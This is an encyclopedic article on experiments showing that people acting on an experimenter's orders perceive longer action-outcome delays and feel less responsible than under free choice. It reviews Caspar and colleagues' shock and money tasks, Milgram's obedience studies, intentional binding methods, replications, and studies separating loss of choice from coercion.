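# Reduced sense of agency when acting under coercive instruction

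## Felt authorship of an action and how it is measured

The sense of agency, or felt authorship, is the experience of controlling one's own action and, through it, an event in the world. People have it during most deliberate actions, but experiments since 2016 suggest that it weakens when they act on someone else's order. When an experimenter tells participants to press a key, they judge the delay between the keypress and its outcome to be longer than when they choose for themselves, and they rate themselves as less responsible. The research grew out of older studies of obedience and is relevant to the common legal defense that the accused was only obeying orders.

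Caspar, Christensen and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). They recruited pairs of women students who did not know each other. In a trial of the version with electric shocks, the two sit face to face across a table with a keyboard between them. One is the agent, and the other, the victim, has electrodes on her left hand, which the agent can see. An experimenter stands next to the agent, looks at her and orders her to give a shock. The agent presses the F key when she chooses. A fraction of a second later she hears a tone, the victim's hand twitches, and the agent earns five pence. She then writes how many milliseconds she thinks passed between her keypress and the tone, on an answer sheet hidden behind a barrier. The true delay is 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, in random order, but she knows only that it varies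 between 0 and 1,000. If the order is to spare the victim, the agent presses H, hears the same tone and earns nothing.

Sixty such trials make up the coercive condition. An order counts as "coercive" here even if the experimenter threatens nobody. In the free-choice condition, the experimenter looks elsewhere and the agent decides on each trial whether to shock. In the passive condition, the experimenter pushes the agent's finger down on the key at unpredictable moments, so the agent makes no voluntary movement. Later the two women swap roles. The agents gave longer estimates under orders than in free choice, and Caspar and colleagues took this as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. It is not obvious why estimates in milliseconds should reveal a person's sense of agency.

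### The feeling and the judgement

The definition covers control over both a movement and its effects, and a person can have the first without the second. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of the "close door" buttons in lifts, many of which apparently do nothing. Someone who presses one of these controls her finger but not the door, and she usually doesn't notice. The sense of agency also differs from the sense that one's body is one's own. In the passive condition, the finger on the key is still the participant's, but someone else moves it.

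The experience of authoring an action is usually faint, which makes it hard to study. Moore describes it as a background buzz of control, present while people are thinking about something else. He distinguishes this immediate feeling of agency, which depends on how the brain controls movement, from the judgement of agency, which people make when they ask themselves whether they did something. The judgement draws on whatever they know about the situation. If someone alone in a room presses a switch and gets an unexpected result, the mismatch counts against a feeling of agency, but she may well conclude that she caused the result because nobody else was there.

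The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency do not always change together. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012) used a task in which actions produced outcomes only some of the time, and found that an indirect measure of agency diverged from people's explicit reports. Wolpe and Rowe (2014) add in *Beyond the “urge to move”* that the two are not fully separate, since the judgement may in turn influence the feeling.

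The other measure used in the coercion studies, a responsibility rating, captures felt authorship less directly. Caspar and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment to rate how responsible they had felt in each condition, from 0 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible"). A participant might be sure that she delivered the shock but still give a low rating because she thinks the person who gave the order should be held responsible.

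### Milgram's experiment and the trouble with asking

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the best-known study of obedience, provided little evidence about what the obedient person experiences. Milgram ordered volunteers to punish a "learner" with increasingly severe electric shocks from a generator with 30 levels, from 15 to 450 volts, and labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". When volunteers wavered, the experimenter used phrases such as "It is absolutely essential that you continue", according to an Open University course text. Of 40 volunteers, 26 went on to the highest level and 14 broke off, many of them in visible distress. Across all of Milgram's variants, the average rate of full obedience was lower, about 43% according to a 2014 meta-analysis cited in FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open teaching resource. In his 1974 book, also called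 *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people come to regard themselves as instruments of another person's wishes and no longer as responsible for what they do. He called this the agentic state, though it is a state of reduced agency in the sense used here. His evidence for it was limited because the generator was a fake and the learner was an actor, so some volunteers may have guessed that nobody was being hurt. Researchers also had only the volunteers' own reports of how they felt about their part.

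Caspar and colleagues dealt with the first limit by using real shocks and having each participant take both roles, so that agents who had already been victims knew what the shocks felt like. The resulting situation was much milder than Milgram's, because both women had consented and the shocks were painful but brief. The design was built to study what acting under orders is like, and because the situation was so mild, it does not show how far people will go under orders.

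The second limit is harder to remove. Someone who has done harm may escape blame or punishment by saying that she did not feel responsible. Caspar and colleagues call this benefit "secondary gain", and they mention two other influences on self-report, the wish to give a socially acceptable answer and the need to reconcile one's conduct with one's self-image. These influences can raise or lower the responsibility people report, since a participant who wants to seem decent may accept more blame than she felt at the time. Such motives are less likely to affect an estimate of a delay, because a participant who hopes to look innocent has no obvious reason to write 450 milliseconds rather than 370.

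### The clock method

The idea that time estimates carry information about agency comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine participants watched a hand circle an on-screen clock face once every 2,560 milliseconds, so each "minute" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. They reported where the hand was when a particular event occurred. Wilhelm Wundt had introduced clocks of this sort to study perception, and in the 1980s Benjamin Libet used one to investigate when people become aware of intending to move.

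Haggard and colleagues first had participants judge the time of four events, each presented alone: a keypress made whenever the participant liked, an involuntary hand twitch, a click and a tone. A magnetic pulse through the skull, over the part of the brain that controls movement, produced the twitch. The same device, aimed at a different part of the head, made the click without causing any movement. These judgments gave a baseline error for each event. The experimenters then played a tone 250 milliseconds after each keypress, twitch or click, and participants timed either the first event or the tone. Subtracting the baseline error from the new error gives the shift that the pairing produced.

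On average, participants judged a voluntary keypress on its own to have happened 6 milliseconds later than it did. When a tone followed, they judged the keypress to be 21 milliseconds late, a shift of 15 milliseconds towards the tone. They judged a tone on its own to be 15 milliseconds late and a tone after their own keypress to be 31 milliseconds early, a shift of 46 milliseconds towards the keypress. The last column of the table adds the two shifts.

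| Event before the tone | Shift of that event (ms) | Shift of the tone (ms) | Change in the perceived interval (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | +15 | −46 | −61 |
| Magnetically induced twitch | −27 | +31 | +58 |
| Click without movement | −7 | −8 | −1 |

Voluntary actions made the interval seem shorter than it was, involuntary twitches made it seem longer, and a click alone had little effect. Haggard and colleagues named the shortening "intentional binding" and proposed that the brain ties intentional actions to their effects to build a coherent experience of agency. Many researchers have since used binding as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

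However, the twitch is surprising as well as unintended, and Haggard and colleagues acknowledged that the surprise might account for the lengthening. A person who decides when to press also knows when to expect the tone. Researchers still dispute whether binding reflects agency or only the expectation that a cause will have its effect. Many, including Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) in *Decoding time from space*, use the term "temporal binding", which leaves the question open.

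A second experiment in the 2002 paper tested how the effect depends on the length and predictability of the delay. Twelve new participants pressed a key and heard a tone after 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone's perceived time shifted towards the action by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delay varied at random, it shifted towards the action by 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and slightly away from it at the two longer ones. The coercion experiment also varied its delays at random, and two of its three delays were longer than 450 milliseconds. It measured binding differently, so the figures cannot be compared directly, but the 2002 result for a fixed 250-millisecond delay, taken alone, might make binding seem more robust than it is.

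Han and colleagues list several errors that come from reading a moving clock hand. People remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, attention to the clock competes with attention to the event, and a keypress can last more than 200 milliseconds, so one person may time its beginning and another its middle. Subtracting a baseline removes these errors if they are the same in both conditions, but not if pairing the events changes how people divide their attention.

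### The interval estimate

Caspar and colleagues used a simpler method, in which participants state how long the delay was. Participants don't need a clock, so they can watch the victim. A single estimate means little by itself, because few people have a firm idea of what 400 milliseconds feels like, and one participant may say 400 for a delay that another would call 250. The experimenters therefore compared each participant's estimates across conditions and interpreted longer estimates as weaker binding. They told participants to use the whole range from 1 to 1,000 and not to round, and they excluded anyone whose estimates did not rise with the true delay. In the first experiment, they excluded two of the 60 participants for this reason.

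The two methods may not be interchangeable, though researchers often treat them as if they were. In the clock method, participants report when each event seemed to happen and the experimenter calculates the interval, whereas in direct estimation participants report the interval themselves. Han and colleagues describe a study by Siebertz and Jansen that compared the two methods and found moderate evidence that their binding scores were uncorrelated, with the clock scores more reliable. If this lack of correlation holds generally, the clock experiments of 2002 provide less support for interval estimates made under orders than the shared name "binding" suggests.

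The measure also does not work well for individuals. Wolpe and Rowe point out that binding usually appears in group averages, that individuals vary widely, and that many show no effect. A study can report that estimates were longer on average under orders, but it would be a mistake to treat one defendant's estimates as a test of whether he felt like the author of his actions.

### What brain recordings pick up

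Research on felt authorship often uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record small voltage changes produced by large groups of nerve cells active together. The response to a single tone is too small to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so researchers repeat the tone many times, align the recordings to its onset and average them. Activity unrelated to the tone largely cancels out, leaving a wave called an event-related potential. One of the wave's typical peaks is the auditory N1, a negative peak about a tenth of a second after a sound. Researchers use its size to measure how strongly the brain processes the tone. Kühn, Nenchev and colleagues (2011), in *Whodunnit?*, compared potentials to tones that participants believed they had triggered with potentials to tones that they did not believe they had triggered.

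Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the flow of oxygen-rich blood into active brain tissue, which slightly changes the magnetic signal. The scanner can locate this change to within a few millimetres, but the blood responds over several seconds, so fMRI is good at showing where activity differs between two conditions and poor at showing exactly when. EEG is precise about timing but poor at showing location. Neither method measures feelings directly. A smaller N1 in the EEG when people act under orders means that the brain responded less to the tone, and further argument is needed to conclude that they had a weaker sense of having caused it.

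### Causing, intending, wanting and feeling

Talk of an action that was "not really mine" can run together four things which the experiments allow one to separate.

Whether someone *caused* an outcome depends on what made it happen. When a magnetic pulse makes a participant's hand twitch and a tone follows, she has done nothing in the ordinary sense. In the passive condition, her finger goes down on the key only because someone pushes it. A person can also be certain that he acted but unsure whether he caused the outcome. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, describes a member of a firing squad who knows that he pulled the trigger but cannot tell whether he killed the prisoner, because he does not know whether his rifle held a live round or a blank.

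*Intending* an outcome means acting in order to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. An agent who obeys an order to give a shock presses F rather than H because F gives the shock. She chooses when to press and knows what will follow, so her movement is intentional rather than involuntary, however the order affects her experience of it.

*Wanting* an outcome means favouring it, either for itself or as a means to something else. A person can want something and not act on it. For example, an agent in the free-choice condition may want the five pence and still press H. An agent under orders might want several things, including the money, the experimenter's approval, an end to the session or the victim's comfort, and her keypress does not show which of these influenced her.

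The sense of agency is the feeling that one brought about an outcome, and it can be wrong in both directions. The person pressing the lift button that does not work has the feeling without having caused anything. Moore also quotes a patient with schizophrenia who watches his own fingers pick up a pen and reports that he does not control them. Haggard, in *Human volition*, further distinguishes two experiences, intending to act and then controlling the action.

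Interval estimates are evidence, at best, about the last of the four. In their second experiment, Caspar and colleagues also asked agents how often they would have disobeyed if they could have, on a scale from −3 ("almost never") to +3 ("almost all the time"). That question comes closer to measuring wanting, but only partly, since someone may wish to refuse out of sympathy, dislike of the experimenter or boredom. An agent who answered +3 could still have given every shock she was ordered to give, on purpose and fully aware of what the key did.

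## Perceived delay between action and outcome under orders

Caspar and colleagues ran two versions of their first experiment. The agent gave the victim electric shocks in one version (19 women in the final analysis) and took money from her in the other (39 women). In the money version, both women started with £20. Each time the agent pressed the key for harm, she took five pence from the victim, and her screen showed a coin moving from the victim's moneybag to her own. The victim could not see this screen and did not know which key took her money, so she could not tell from a single trial whether she had lost any, whereas a victim in the shock version always knew from the pain whether she had been shocked.

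Each participant made 240 keypresses as agent, 60 in each of four conditions, and watched another 240 as victim. As agent, she started with one of two control conditions, either the passive condition or an active one in which she pressed the space bar whenever she liked. The free-choice condition came next, followed by orders and then the other control condition. The experimenters always put free choice before orders because they thought agents might otherwise copy the pattern of orders when choosing for themselves. As a result, participants always gave their estimates under orders later than those under free choice, when they had more practice and were perhaps more tired.

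When agents could choose, they took money on an average of 34 of the 60 trials in the money version (range 0 to 60) and gave shocks on an average of 31 in the shock version (range 6 to 60). Women who had been victims before they became agents gave more shocks if they had received more. In the coercive condition, every agent in the shock version received 30 orders to shock and 30 orders not to. In the money version, one experimenter ordered agents to take money on 50 of the 60 trials, and another, who tested the other half of the sample, did so on 30.

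### Size of the difference

On average, agents in the first experiment estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 milliseconds under orders, a difference of 67 milliseconds. Caspar and colleagues then repeated the shock version while recording brain activity, with 20 other women in the final analysis. Their average estimates were 366 milliseconds when they chose freely and 424.5 milliseconds under orders, a difference of 58.5 milliseconds.

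The researchers tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the average difference between conditions with how much that difference varies from person to person. The ratio of the two, F, was 22.74 in the first experiment (p < 0.001) and 15.12 in the second (p = 0.001), so gaps this large would be very rare if orders had no effect on the estimates. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with the condition after other known sources are removed, was 0.31 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second. These values are high, but they depend on how consistently people shifted as well as how far. The shift was about a fifteenth of a second, and Scientific American's *How Nazi's Defense of "Just Following Orders" Plays Out in the Mind* (2016) quotes a description of it as "small, but significant".

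Judging by their degrees of freedom, the tests also included only 52 of the 58 women in the first experiment and 17 of the 20 in the second. This is probably because the analysis divided each condition into trials with and without harm, so an agent who always or never harmed the victim in free choice had no estimates for one of these categories.

### Why the distance from the true delay means little

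The three delays occurred equally often, so the true average was (200 + 500 + 800) / 3 = 500 milliseconds. In the first experiment, agents underestimated this average by 130 milliseconds in free choice and by 63 under orders. In the second, they underestimated it by 134 and 75.5. Orders roughly halved the underestimate, but the share of binding they removed is unknown because nobody knows what these participants would have estimated without any binding.

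Suppose a participant's average estimate equals k × (500 − b), where b is the number of milliseconds by which binding shortens the delay for her and k reflects her habit of writing high or low numbers. An estimate of 370 could mean that k is 1 and b is 130, or equally that k is 0.74 and there is no binding (b is zero). But if k is the same in both conditions, her two averages can differ only if b differs, which is why the finding is based on comparing the conditions.

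In a later experiment, reported in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) had some participants do the shock task inside an MRI scanner and others at an ordinary computer. When choosing freely, people in the scanner underestimated the delay by 73 milliseconds on average and people at the computer by 192, although the overall size of their errors was similar. This difference is not enough to conclude that lying in a scanner removes most of a person's sense of agency.

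The difference between conditions equals k multiplied by the change in b, so a participant who spreads her answers widely contributes more to the average than one who uses a narrow range. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* by converting estimates to z-scores, using each participant's own mean and standard deviation. The difference also doesn't show whether orders lengthened the estimates or free choice shortened them. In the first 2016 experiment, estimates in free choice were shorter than those in the active control condition as well as those under orders.

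### The comparison with passive movement

When people acted under orders, their estimates of the delay did not differ significantly from those in the passive condition (p > 0.6 in the first experiment and p > 0.9 in the second). Caspar and colleagues concluded that people experience actions under orders "in some ways as if they were passive".

A high p value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a real difference that the experiment was too small to detect. With 20 participants, this kind of test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about two thirds of the standard deviation between individuals. The F value for orders against free choice in the second experiment implies a standard deviation of roughly 60 milliseconds. If people varied as much in the comparison with passive movement, the experiment could easily have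 missed a true difference of 30 or 40 milliseconds, which is more than half the size of the main finding.

To support the claim that two conditions are the same, researchers can set in advance the smallest difference that would matter and show that all plausible values of the difference are smaller. They can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. By convention, a value above 3 supports an effect, a value below one third supports its absence, and anything in between is inconclusive. The p values from 2016 neither rule out a difference large enough to matter nor measure support for the absence of an effect.

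The passive condition of the first experiment also differed from the coercive one in ways other than the lack of a voluntary movement. The agent's finger rested on the space bar, her screen was blank and the experimenter was touching her. The two conditions could therefore have produced similar averages for different reasons. Agents in the second experiment distinguished between them, rating themselves more responsible under orders than when the experimenter moved their finger.

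### Orders to spare the victim

Many of the orders told the agent to leave the victim alone. If distress about harming someone had lengthened the estimates, the effect of orders should have been larger on trials where the victim was harmed. Caspar and colleagues found no significant sign of this in either experiment (p = 0.099 and p > 0.5 for the interaction between condition and outcome). They described the lengthening as "a contextual effect of receiving coercive instructions", which does not depend on what a particular order says.

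The value of 0.099 leaves some room for doubt, which outsiders cannot resolve from the public data. *Data for "Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain"* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) contains each participant's average for four conditions, but single trials are available only on request. In the money version, estimates were shorter on trials when the agent harmed the victim by taking money (352 milliseconds) than when she did not (375 milliseconds), whether or not she was acting on orders. She profited from every harm, so this difference could reflect her gain as easily as the victim's loss.

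Two later MRI studies, *When the brain says "No!"* (2024) and *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), compared orders to shock with orders not to shock and allowed agents to disobey. In both, agents estimated somewhat longer delays after an order *not* to shock, the opposite of what would be expected if distress about harm lengthened the estimates. This evidence is weak, because the Bayes factors (0.44 and 0.25) lean against any difference. In the 2024 study, the result also seemed to come mostly from trials in which agents gave a shock despite being told not to.

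An agent's estimates of the delay seem to lengthen even when she obeys an order not to harm the victim. She gives up five pence on such a trial, but she has done nothing to the victim that she would need to disown. It is therefore hard to interpret a long estimate as a sign that she objected to the outcome.

One analysis counts against the idea that orders lengthen the estimated delay only when they make agents do more harm than they would have chosen. In the shock version, an agent who had freely given 6 shocks was then ordered to give 30, as was one who had given 60. Caspar and colleagues added the gap between the number of harms each participant chose and the number ordered to the analysis as a covariate. If reluctance explained the longer estimates, the effect should have been largest in agents whose orders went furthest beyond their own choices. The gap did not predict the estimates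 (p > 0.7), and the effect of orders remained. However, the gap is a crude measure of reluctance, because two agents who each chose 30 shocks may have felt very differently about giving them.

### An online replication

In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the money version online from Utrecht during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants were always agents and the victim was a confederate, so participants could not take revenge for an earlier loss or imitate what the other person had done. One group started with a block of 60 free choices and the other with 60 orders. The experimenter explained the game in a video meeting and then left. A recorded male voice gave the orders in Dutch ("Take the money!" or "Do not take the money!"), and on those trials only the ordered key worked. Participants estimated each delay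 on a slider that displayed no number.

The analysis included 42 of the 45 people who completed the experiment. Their delay estimates averaged 348.45 milliseconds in free choice and 369.75 under orders, a difference of 21.3 (p = 0.002). The difference was similar whether participants began with free choice or with orders (p = 0.86 for the interaction with block order), so the fixed sequence used in 2016 probably does not explain the original result. The difference also did not depend significantly on whether the agent took money (p = 0.83). However, participants who began with free choice took money on 36% of their free trials, compared with 14% among those who began with orders, and they felt more autonomous while choosing.

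The difference was only about a third of the 67 milliseconds found in 2016. Akyüz and colleagues point out that participants at home are harder to control, which adds noise, and that they did not check whether participants believed the other player was real. Their statistical model may also make the result look more certain than it is, because it allowed participants to differ in their average estimate but not in how strongly orders affected them. It therefore treats thousands of trials from 42 people almost as if they were independent evidence about the effect of orders.

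Online measurement adds further doubt. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, asked people online either to estimate delays or to reproduce them by pressing a key twice, and compared delays participants caused with delays they only watched. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns across delays from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds. Akyüz and colleagues used the same method and delays in both conditions, so a slow computer alone could not have produced their result, but the effect might differ with other delays or another way of answering.

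### Other replications and failures

In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, members of the original team, found the effect again in the laboratory. They examined whether the spoken order itself could be responsible, since it adds an event that free-choice trials lack. Agents gave longer estimates under orders whether or not the orders were predictable, and the researchers concluded that the added event could not explain the effect. As in 2016, the effect did not depend on whether a shock followed.

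The 2020 study by Caspar and colleagues found clear evidence of longer interval estimates under orders in 39 civilian students (Bayes factor 55), but evidence against this effect in 38 junior military cadets (Bayes factor 0.26). A second study found longer estimates under orders in senior cadets but not in junior cadets or privates. Junior cadets' estimates were already longer than civilians' when they chose freely, which suggests that they did not keep a civilian's sense of agency under orders. It made no difference whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders.

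In the 2021 scanner experiment, orders had no effect on the estimates of the 25 agents in the scanner. The 25 agents outside it showed a small effect (p = 0.036), but only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. Caspar and colleagues suggest that orders had less influence in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room. The Utrecht result makes this explanation less convincing, since those participants could not see an experimenter either.

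Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, also found no significant overall effect (p = 0.15) in 27 students who believed they were shocking a stranger. Orders lengthened estimates by about 24 milliseconds when the tone was emotionally unpleasant and not at all when it was pleasant. The coercion was also weaker in one sense. A red frame on the screen ordered a shock on half of the trials, but participants gave shocks on about two thirds, so they seem to have made their own choice when no frame appeared. This would dilute any effect of orders.

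| Experiment | People analysed | Free choice (ms) | Under orders (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | 58 | 370 | 437 | +67 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | 20 | 366 | 424.5 | +58.5 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | 25 | 427 | 426 | −1 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | 25 | 308 | 324 | +16 |
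| Niu and colleagues, 2023, both kinds of tone | 27 | 373 | 384 | +11 |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | 42 | 348 | 370 | +21 |

The 2021 figures are converted from the reported underestimates, using the true average delay of 500 milliseconds, and the 2023 figures are averages over the two kinds of tone. Estimates were longer under orders in five of the six rows, but the later differences were all much smaller than those of 2016. Samples of 25 or 27 are too small to detect an effect of 10 or 20 milliseconds reliably, so the non-significant results do not show that orders had no effect. Only the 2023 and 2024 experiments were run by groups that included none of the original researchers, and one of the two found a significant overall difference.

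## Free choice, neutral instruction and command compared

The coercive condition in Caspar and colleagues' 2016 study differed from free choice in at least two ways. An experimenter stood beside the agent and gave orders, and the agent no longer decided which key to press. Either change might have lengthened the agent's estimates. Caspar and colleagues cited earlier evidence that binding weakens when people have fewer actions to choose from, and suggested that the same mechanism might underlie the effect of coercion. If so, a polite instruction to press a harmless key should also lengthen estimates, and the effect would depend less on authority than it seems to.

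The conditions can be ranked by how much they leave to the participant. She has the most choice when she can press any of many keys, and less when there are only a few. Next is a neutral instruction, where she presses the one key she is told to and nobody is harmed. A command to harm someone ranks below that, and the passive condition ranks last. Comparing free choice with a command leaves out the neutral instruction, so it cannot separate the effect of the command from the effect of having no choice.

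### The active control of 2016

The 2016 experiments included an active control condition with neither orders nor harm. In the first experiment's active control, the only key was the space bar, so the agent could choose when to act but not which key to press. She estimated longer delays than in free choice (p = 0.007), as expected if choosing between keys shortens the perceived delay. But free choice also involved money, another person's loss or pain, and, in the money version, a moving coin to watch. Any of these could also have shortened the perceived delay.

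In their second experiment, Caspar and colleagues let agents in the active control press either F or H, giving them as many options as in free choice. Estimates in the two conditions no longer differed significantly (p > 0.09). This fits the idea that choice caused the earlier difference, but the second experiment included only 20 people, compared with 57 in the first. A sample that small had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one.

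Comparing orders with the active control, in which the agent pressed the space bar, would be more useful, because in both conditions the agent moves voluntarily but cannot choose which key to press. The 2016 article reports tests of free choice against the active control and of orders against the passive condition, but not this comparison. The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because orders involved shocks or losses and pressing the space bar did not.

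### Seven keys, three keys or one

Caspar and colleagues relied on earlier evidence from Barlas and Obhi (2013), *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*. Barlas and Obhi gave participants a pad with seven buttons and told them before each block to press one particular button, any of three, or any of the seven. Every button produced the same tone 200 milliseconds later, so participants had no reason to prefer one. Participants used the clock method to judge when the keypress or the tone occurred. The analysis included 23 of the 24 participants.

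The table uses the average errors that Barlas and Obhi report. A negative error means that participants judged the event to be earlier than it was. Binding is the shift of the keypress minus the shift of the tone.

| Buttons available | Error, keypress alone (ms) | Error, keypress before a tone (ms) | Shift of keypress (ms) | Shift of tone (ms) | Binding (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −36 | −13 | +23 | +11 | 12 |
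| Three | −19 | −13 | +6 | −24 | 30 |
| Seven | −58 | −11 | +47 | −20 | 67 |

Binding rises steadily in the last column. It was significantly stronger with seven buttons than with one, but three buttons did not differ significantly from either. The review *Social Agency as a continuum* describes the result as a linear increase, which is more than the statistics support. The tests were also one-sided, and on a two-sided test the difference between seven buttons and one would narrowly miss the usual threshold (p of about 0.06).

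The other columns show that when a tone followed, participants judged the time of their keypresses almost identically however many buttons they had. The differences in the keypress shift come almost entirely from the baseline blocks, in which the keypress had no outcome. Barlas and Obhi argue that subtracting the baseline removes any effect of the extra mental work of choosing, since that work is present with and without a tone. But the number of buttons affected the judgements mainly when there was no tone, so it is hard to interpret the result as a change in how people connect an action with its outcome. This effect accounts for about 22 of the 55 milliseconds between the lowest and highest binding scores.

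The shift in the perceived time of the tone is better evidence. The tone shifted towards the keypress when participants had three or seven buttons and slightly away from it when they had one, so the effect seems to depend more on having several options than on how many there are. The one-button result is odd, however, because the original binding experiment of 2002 also allowed only one action and found a shift of 46 milliseconds towards the keypress. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect unusually weak binding in the one-button condition.

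Barlas (2016) notes in her doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Freedom and Choice in Action Selection*, that the single button was always the same one and the three buttons were always the same three. Participants with no choice also repeated one movement 30 times in a block, while those with seven buttons could vary theirs.

Barlas and Obhi suggest, but did not test, an explanation for how choosing might strengthen binding. On one theory of action selection, the brain prepares several possible movements at once, and these inhibit one another until one is selected. A movement selected over six alternatives might leave a stronger trace than one that had no alternatives.

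### A gradient or a step

Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, avoided the problem of fixed buttons. Their participants had four arrow keys, and one to four arrowheads on the screen showed which keys were allowed, in combinations that changed from trial to trial. After the keypress, a new arrowhead appeared with a beep, and participants estimated the delay between the keypress and the beep on a scale from 1 to 1,000 milliseconds. This new arrowhead pointed the same way as the pressed key on half of the trials. The analysis included 22 people.

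Average estimates fell from 432 milliseconds with one key to 419, 413 and 407 with two, three and four. In separate trials, participants rated their control over the outcome on a scale from 1 to 6, and these ratings rose from 3.32 with one key to 3.87 with four. Response times did not differ significantly with the number of keys, so choosing probably did not take longer. An arrow on a screen was enough to produce the effect, without harm to anyone or orders from an experimenter.

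Barlas and Kopp found a significant linear trend in the estimates (p = 0.003), but this does not establish a smooth gradient, because the test will also give a positive result if estimates drop once, between one key and two, and then stay level. The averages suggest that the shape differs between delays.

| True delay (ms) | One key | Two keys | Three keys | Four keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 221 | 234 | 234 | 228 |
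| 300 | 436 | 424 | 412 | 403 |
| 500 | 638 | 599 | 591 | 591 |

The number of keys had no significant effect at the shortest delay. At 300 milliseconds, the estimates fell fairly evenly as the number of keys increased, whereas at 500 milliseconds most of the drop came between one key and two.

Barlas found a different pattern in an experiment in her thesis, which again offered one to four keys but used pleasant or unpleasant piano chords as outcomes. Binding was stronger with four keys than with one, two or three, while ratings of control rose steadily with the number of keys. If having any choice were enough to strengthen binding, two keys should have done so. Together, these experiments suggest that binding tends to be stronger when people have more options, but they don't show that it rises steadily with each added option or in a single step once people have a choice. Ratings of control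 look more like a steady rise.

Choice may also matter less when the outcome is bad. In another experiment in the thesis, participants felt more control over pleasant chords when they had chosen the key than when they had followed an instruction, but Barlas found no such difference for unpleasant chords. The interval estimates did not depend on whether the chord was pleasant. An unpleasant chord is much milder than an electric shock, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about harmless keypresses apply unchanged to orders to hurt someone.

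### Instructions from a person or a robot

A neutral instruction can also come from a person, which makes it more like an order. Barlas (2019), in *When robots tell you what to do*, compared free choice between two keys with spoken instructions from a human and from a humanoid robot. Slides from her later talk, *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (2022), describe the design. In the first experiment, 60 participants each completed four blocks of 80 trials. Depending on the block, they chose the left or right key, followed a human's instruction ("Right!"), followed the robot's instruction, or had their finger moved for them. A tone followed after 200 to 800 milliseconds. Half of the participants learned that the robot made its own decisions, and the other half that someone had programmed its instructions in advance. The second experiment, with 48 participants, replaced the tone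 with neutral, positive or negative visual outcomes.

In both experiments, binding and ratings of control were higher when participants chose for themselves. Barlas found no difference between human and robot instructions, whether or not the robot was described as autonomous, but participants who thought the robot more human-like reported more control when following its instructions. Since nobody was harmed and neither instructor applied any pressure, being told which key to press seems to be enough to weaken binding.

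Instruction had a modest effect on binding in these experiments, with a partial eta squared of about 0.1 or less, compared with 0.31 and 0.49 for orders in 2016. The gap could mean that coercion has an effect beyond the loss of choice. It could also come from differences in the designs, such as the number of conditions compared.

Not every study finds an effect of choice. Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021), in *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, restricted participants' ability to decide how and when to act and found no evidence that this changed binding. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the 2002 experiment produced strong binding with a single key, and concludes that holding an intended action in mind and choosing when to carry it out may be enough for binding. Agents in the coercive condition could still do both.

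In her thesis, Barlas describes an experiment by Wenke, Waszak and Haggard, who varied separately whether participants chose which key to press and whether they chose when to press it. Binding was stronger when either the participant or the instructions determined both choices than when each determined one. The coercive condition of 2016 was mixed in this way, since the experimenter chose the key and the agent chose the moment, whereas in free choice the agent chose both. If the mixture weakened binding, an order that fixed the moment as well as the key might shorten the interval estimates. None of the coercion experiments described so far tested this.

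### What a clean test needs

To separate the effect of being ordered from the effect of having no choice, researchers would need to compare free choice and a command with an instruction that carries no pressure but leads to the same outcomes. Agents would press the same keys, give the same number of shocks and earn the same money in all three conditions. Before every keypress, a voice would tell the agent to choose in the free-choice condition and name a key in the other two, which would differ only in the social pressure to press that key.

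Suppose agents in such an experiment averaged 370 milliseconds in free choice and 437 under orders, as they did in the first experiment of 2016. If they also averaged 437 when instructed without pressure, the lack of choice would explain the whole difference. If they averaged 370, the pressure would explain it. If they averaged 400, the lack of choice would explain 30 milliseconds of the difference and the pressure would explain the other 37.

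It may be impossible to remove social pressure completely, because even when the instruction is an arrow on a screen, an experimenter in a position of authority has asked participants to follow it. Researchers could vary the pressure, for example by having the same person give the same orders either in a recording or while standing next to the participant.

Barlas's robot experiments partly match this design. They changed the speaker while keeping the keys, outcomes and spoken words the same, but they had no coercive speaker to compare with the neutral ones. The 2018 experiment by Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard included harm and gave an instruction in every condition, which makes the events before the keypress more similar across conditions.

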